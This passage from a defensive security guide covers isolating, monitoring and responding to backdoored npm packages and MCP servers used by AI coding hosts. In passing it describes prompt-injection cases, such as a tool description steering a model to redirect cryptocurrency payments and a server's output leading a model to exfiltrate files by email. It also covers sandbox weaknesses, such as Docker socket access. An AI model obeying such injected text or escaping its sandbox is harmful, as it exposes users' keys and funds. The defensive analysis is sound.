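Some monitors only report suspicious activity and leave the response to a person. Others block the connection or kill the process as soon as a rule matches, which removes most of the delay. Microsoft's products did both during a July 2026 compromise of npm packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing messaging interfaces. The payload ran on import, so blocking install scripts would not have helped. Microsoft (2026) reports that its antivirus blocked the malicious files, while its endpoint monitor covered the behaviour, including a detached Node.js process and the download of a further stage.

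Blocking known malicious files is fairly safe because a match is rarely wrong, but blocking on behaviour is riskier. In the earlier example of 10,000 servers and a 1% false-alarm rate, a monitor that killed everything it flagged would interrupt about 100 harmless servers to stop four or five backdoors. Some of the harmless servers could be halfway through changing a database or writing a file, and the user might have to repair the result by hand. Users who lose work this way tend to ask for exceptions, which can later let a backdoor through.

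Refusing a connection is usually less disruptive than killing a process. A refused connection usually produces a failed tool call, which the user can repeat once somebody has approved the address. Killing a process can lose work, and it may not stop the backdoor, because the protocol advises clients to restart a server that exits unexpectedly. A sensible policy is to refuse connections fairly readily and to kill a process only on specific evidence, such as a shell whose input is connected to an outside address. Weaker signs, such as a new address or an unusually busy day, are better reported than acted on.

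### Isolating a local server

An isolated local server runs in a container or under a separate user account with few rights, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. It can't read the user's home directory, and it can connect only to the addresses it needs.

The file limits and the network limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that without network limits a compromised program can send out SSH keys, and without file limits it can easily escape the sandbox and regain network access. *AgentBound* reports a test of this with a server written to steal an SSH key. With no isolation, the server stole the key. With the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. With the files restricted as well, it couldn't read the key.

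The evaluation also included 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. Across the evaluation, the container stopped nine attacks, including two in which the server switched to an attacker's address while running. It didn't stop attacks that stayed within the server's permissions, such as a tool description that told the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments. None of the tests used a reverse shell, but a reverse shell needs the same kind of forbidden connection as those two attacks.

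Isolation added little delay. Containers added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup and less than a millisecond to each later operation, not counting the time to download and install the package.

Popular hosts offer isolation but leave it off by default. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* describes a sandbox, available only on macOS and Linux, that the user enables separately for each local server, with lists of writable folders and permitted domains. VS Code also accepts a portable configuration format that doesn't support the sandbox, so copying a server's entry into that format can lose the protection.

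Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has a sandbox that is off by default. According to Anthropic, it covers only the shell commands that the model runs. Local MCP servers start outside it with the user's full access, though a user who has turned on the sandbox could reasonably assume that it covers them too. To isolate the servers, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, or use Anthropic's separate sandbox program, which can also wrap a single server.

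### What isolation breaks

Two studies indicate how many servers strict isolation would affect. *AgentBound* used a language model to list the permissions that 296 popular servers need. About 83% needed outgoing network access, 74% needed to read files and 49% to write them, while a small minority needed to run system commands. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched the code of 2,562 servers for sensitive functions and found network functions in 56%, file functions in 24%, and functions for controlling processes or system settings in 48%.

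The figures for files and commands differ widely. The studies used different samples, and Li and colleagues counted particular functions in the code, some of which a server may rarely or never use. Li and colleagues' system category also covers more than running commands. Neither study isolated the servers to see which ones failed. Still, both suggest that denying all network access would break most servers, so it is more useful to determine which addresses each one needs.

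A server that needs files can work with one project folder, with read-only access if it doesn't need to write. If the folder is writable, a backdoor could change a build script there that the user later runs outside the container.

A server that needs a shell is harder to isolate. Inside a container, `run_command` can build and test a project if the container has the right tools. It can't restart a service on the laptop or install a program there, which may be what the user wanted. Users then have to choose between a weaker tool and one with full access. When a sandbox blocks something legitimate, VS Code recommends granting narrow extra access, such as one more folder or domain, rather than running the command outside the sandbox.

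Address lists also need upkeep, since a new feature in a legitimate server may fail until somebody updates the list. *AgentBound* looks up the permitted domain names when the server starts and allows connections to the resulting IP addresses. A large web service can change its addresses during the day, and several companies may share the same address.

Errico and colleagues point out that network isolation gives limited protection when an agent uses several MCP servers, because the agent connects them. A malicious server with no network access could return text that leads the model to send a file through an email MCP server.

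### Settings that cancel the protection

The worst mistake is to give the container access to the computer's whole disk, as in the launch entry that Zhao and colleagues wrote. Malicious launch settings succeeded in all their trials because the hosts didn't check the configuration. Mounting only the home directory is almost as bad, since it contains the keys and startup files. Giving the container access to Docker's control socket lets a program inside it start a second container with the whole disk attached.

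Less obvious settings matter too:

- *AgentBound*'s container installs the package before it applies the network rules. An install-time shell could therefore connect during that step, with whatever folders and keys the container already has. Installing with access to the package registry alone would close most of this gap.
- VS Code's sandbox has a list of paths that a server may not read, but no list of the only paths it may read. Users have to name their sensitive folders themselves.
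- VS Code approves tool calls automatically for a sandboxed server. With a loose sandbox, the user gives up the confirmation prompt and gets little in return.
- If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, commands run without it unless the user has changed that setting.

The simplest way to check the isolation is with a harmless test. The defender can put a dummy file in the home directory and start a small test server that tries to read the file and connect to one of the organization's own machines. Both attempts should fail.

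### Responding to a confirmed alert

The first step is to cut the computer's network connection, including Wi-Fi and any VPN. Blocking only the known address is not enough, because attackers can switch to another. During the keyv worm of August 2026, Unit 42 watched the attackers move their entire control infrastructure with a single Ethereum transaction, without changing the malware on victims' machines. The computer should stay on, because a restart would erase the programs in memory.

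Next, before anyone deletes anything, responders should save the list of running processes, the package folder, npm's cache, the host's configuration files and the monitor's records as evidence, along with a copy of the memory if they have the tools. In the axios case, the installer deleted its own script and replaced the package's description file with a clean copy, so `npm ls` and the files on disk showed no trace of the `postinstall` script. Huntress advises treating the mere presence of the dependency's folder as proof of compromise.

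Evidence on the attacker's side disappears too. Huntress analysts had copied the Windows program by 02:17 UTC, and eight minutes later the attacker's server was failing to deliver it to their test machines.

The third step is to look for other ways back in, such as startup entries, new SSH keys, Git hooks and unfamiliar MCP servers. Published analyses of the malware can't rule these out. Tafani-Dereeper found no built-in persistence in the macOS and Linux versions of the axios program, but the attacker could have added it with an ordinary command. Responders should also search other computers for the same addresses. Huntress found 135 computers that had contacted the attacker's server.

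Every password, key and token that the computer could reach then needs replacing from a different machine, because a new password typed on the infected computer may go straight to the attacker. GitHub's advisory on the fake `mcp-server-everything` package, which OSV reproduces, gives the same instruction.

Disconnecting the computer before revoking its credentials may also protect its files. Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm* describes a worm that tries to delete the computer's files when it detects that the credentials it stole have been revoked. Halting Problems is a small analysis site, and going offline might not stop a program that treats a failed check as a revocation, so early copies of the evidence are more valuable. Replacing credentials shouldn't wait for a full investigation, because the attacker can still use stolen keys elsewhere after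 the computer is disconnected. A colleague can start replacing them as soon as the machine is offline.

The last step is to erase the computer and rebuild it. Microsoft also advised AsyncAPI victims to clear their npm and Yarn caches. Rewriting the host's MCP configuration by hand is safer than restoring it.

Uninstalling the package can leave the malware running. OSV's *MAL-2026-2884* (2026) describes `forge-jsx`, an npm package that installed a background program and set it to restart after a reboot on Linux, macOS and Windows. According to SafeDep's *forge-jsxy*, its successor copied itself outside `node_modules` so that `npm uninstall` would not stop it, and its operators could send upgrades directly to infected machines. Removing the package would also have deleted some of the evidence.

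### Whether to pay for prevention or monitoring first

The best argument for prevention is speed. The axios installer needed only seconds, while a professional team needed more than an hour to respond, and most people who install MCP servers have no such team. Blocking install scripts and waiting a day before installing new releases take almost no effort, and either would have stopped that attack. A list of allowed network addresses works without anybody reading an alert, even against payloads that no scanner has seen. Monitoring also requires continuing work, because somebody has to investigate false alarms every week.

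The best argument for monitoring is that prevention always has gaps, and without records nobody learns which one an attacker used. Neither host's built-in sandbox runs on ordinary Windows, and some servers need a shell and open network access to be useful. A new installation rule doesn't help a computer that an attacker has already entered. Public warnings aren't a dependable substitute for monitoring either. The axios attacker also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and deleted outsiders' reports of the attack. Huntress was investigating more than an hour before its staff saw a public warning, and its records showed which computers needed attention.

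An individual or a small team should clearly put prevention first, since an alert protects very little if nobody reads it until after the weekend. A company that already pays for round-the-clock monitoring can immediately add rules for MCP servers at little cost and put most of the new money into isolation. If it can't isolate most of those servers, for example because its developers use Windows and depend on command-running tools, its main defence is monitoring that can refuse connections.

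Even a team that puts prevention first should keep records of outgoing connections for a few months. No analyst has to review these records until something goes wrong. Without them, a team that learns of a backdoored package weeks later can't tell which computers connected to the attacker, and may have to rebuild all of them.
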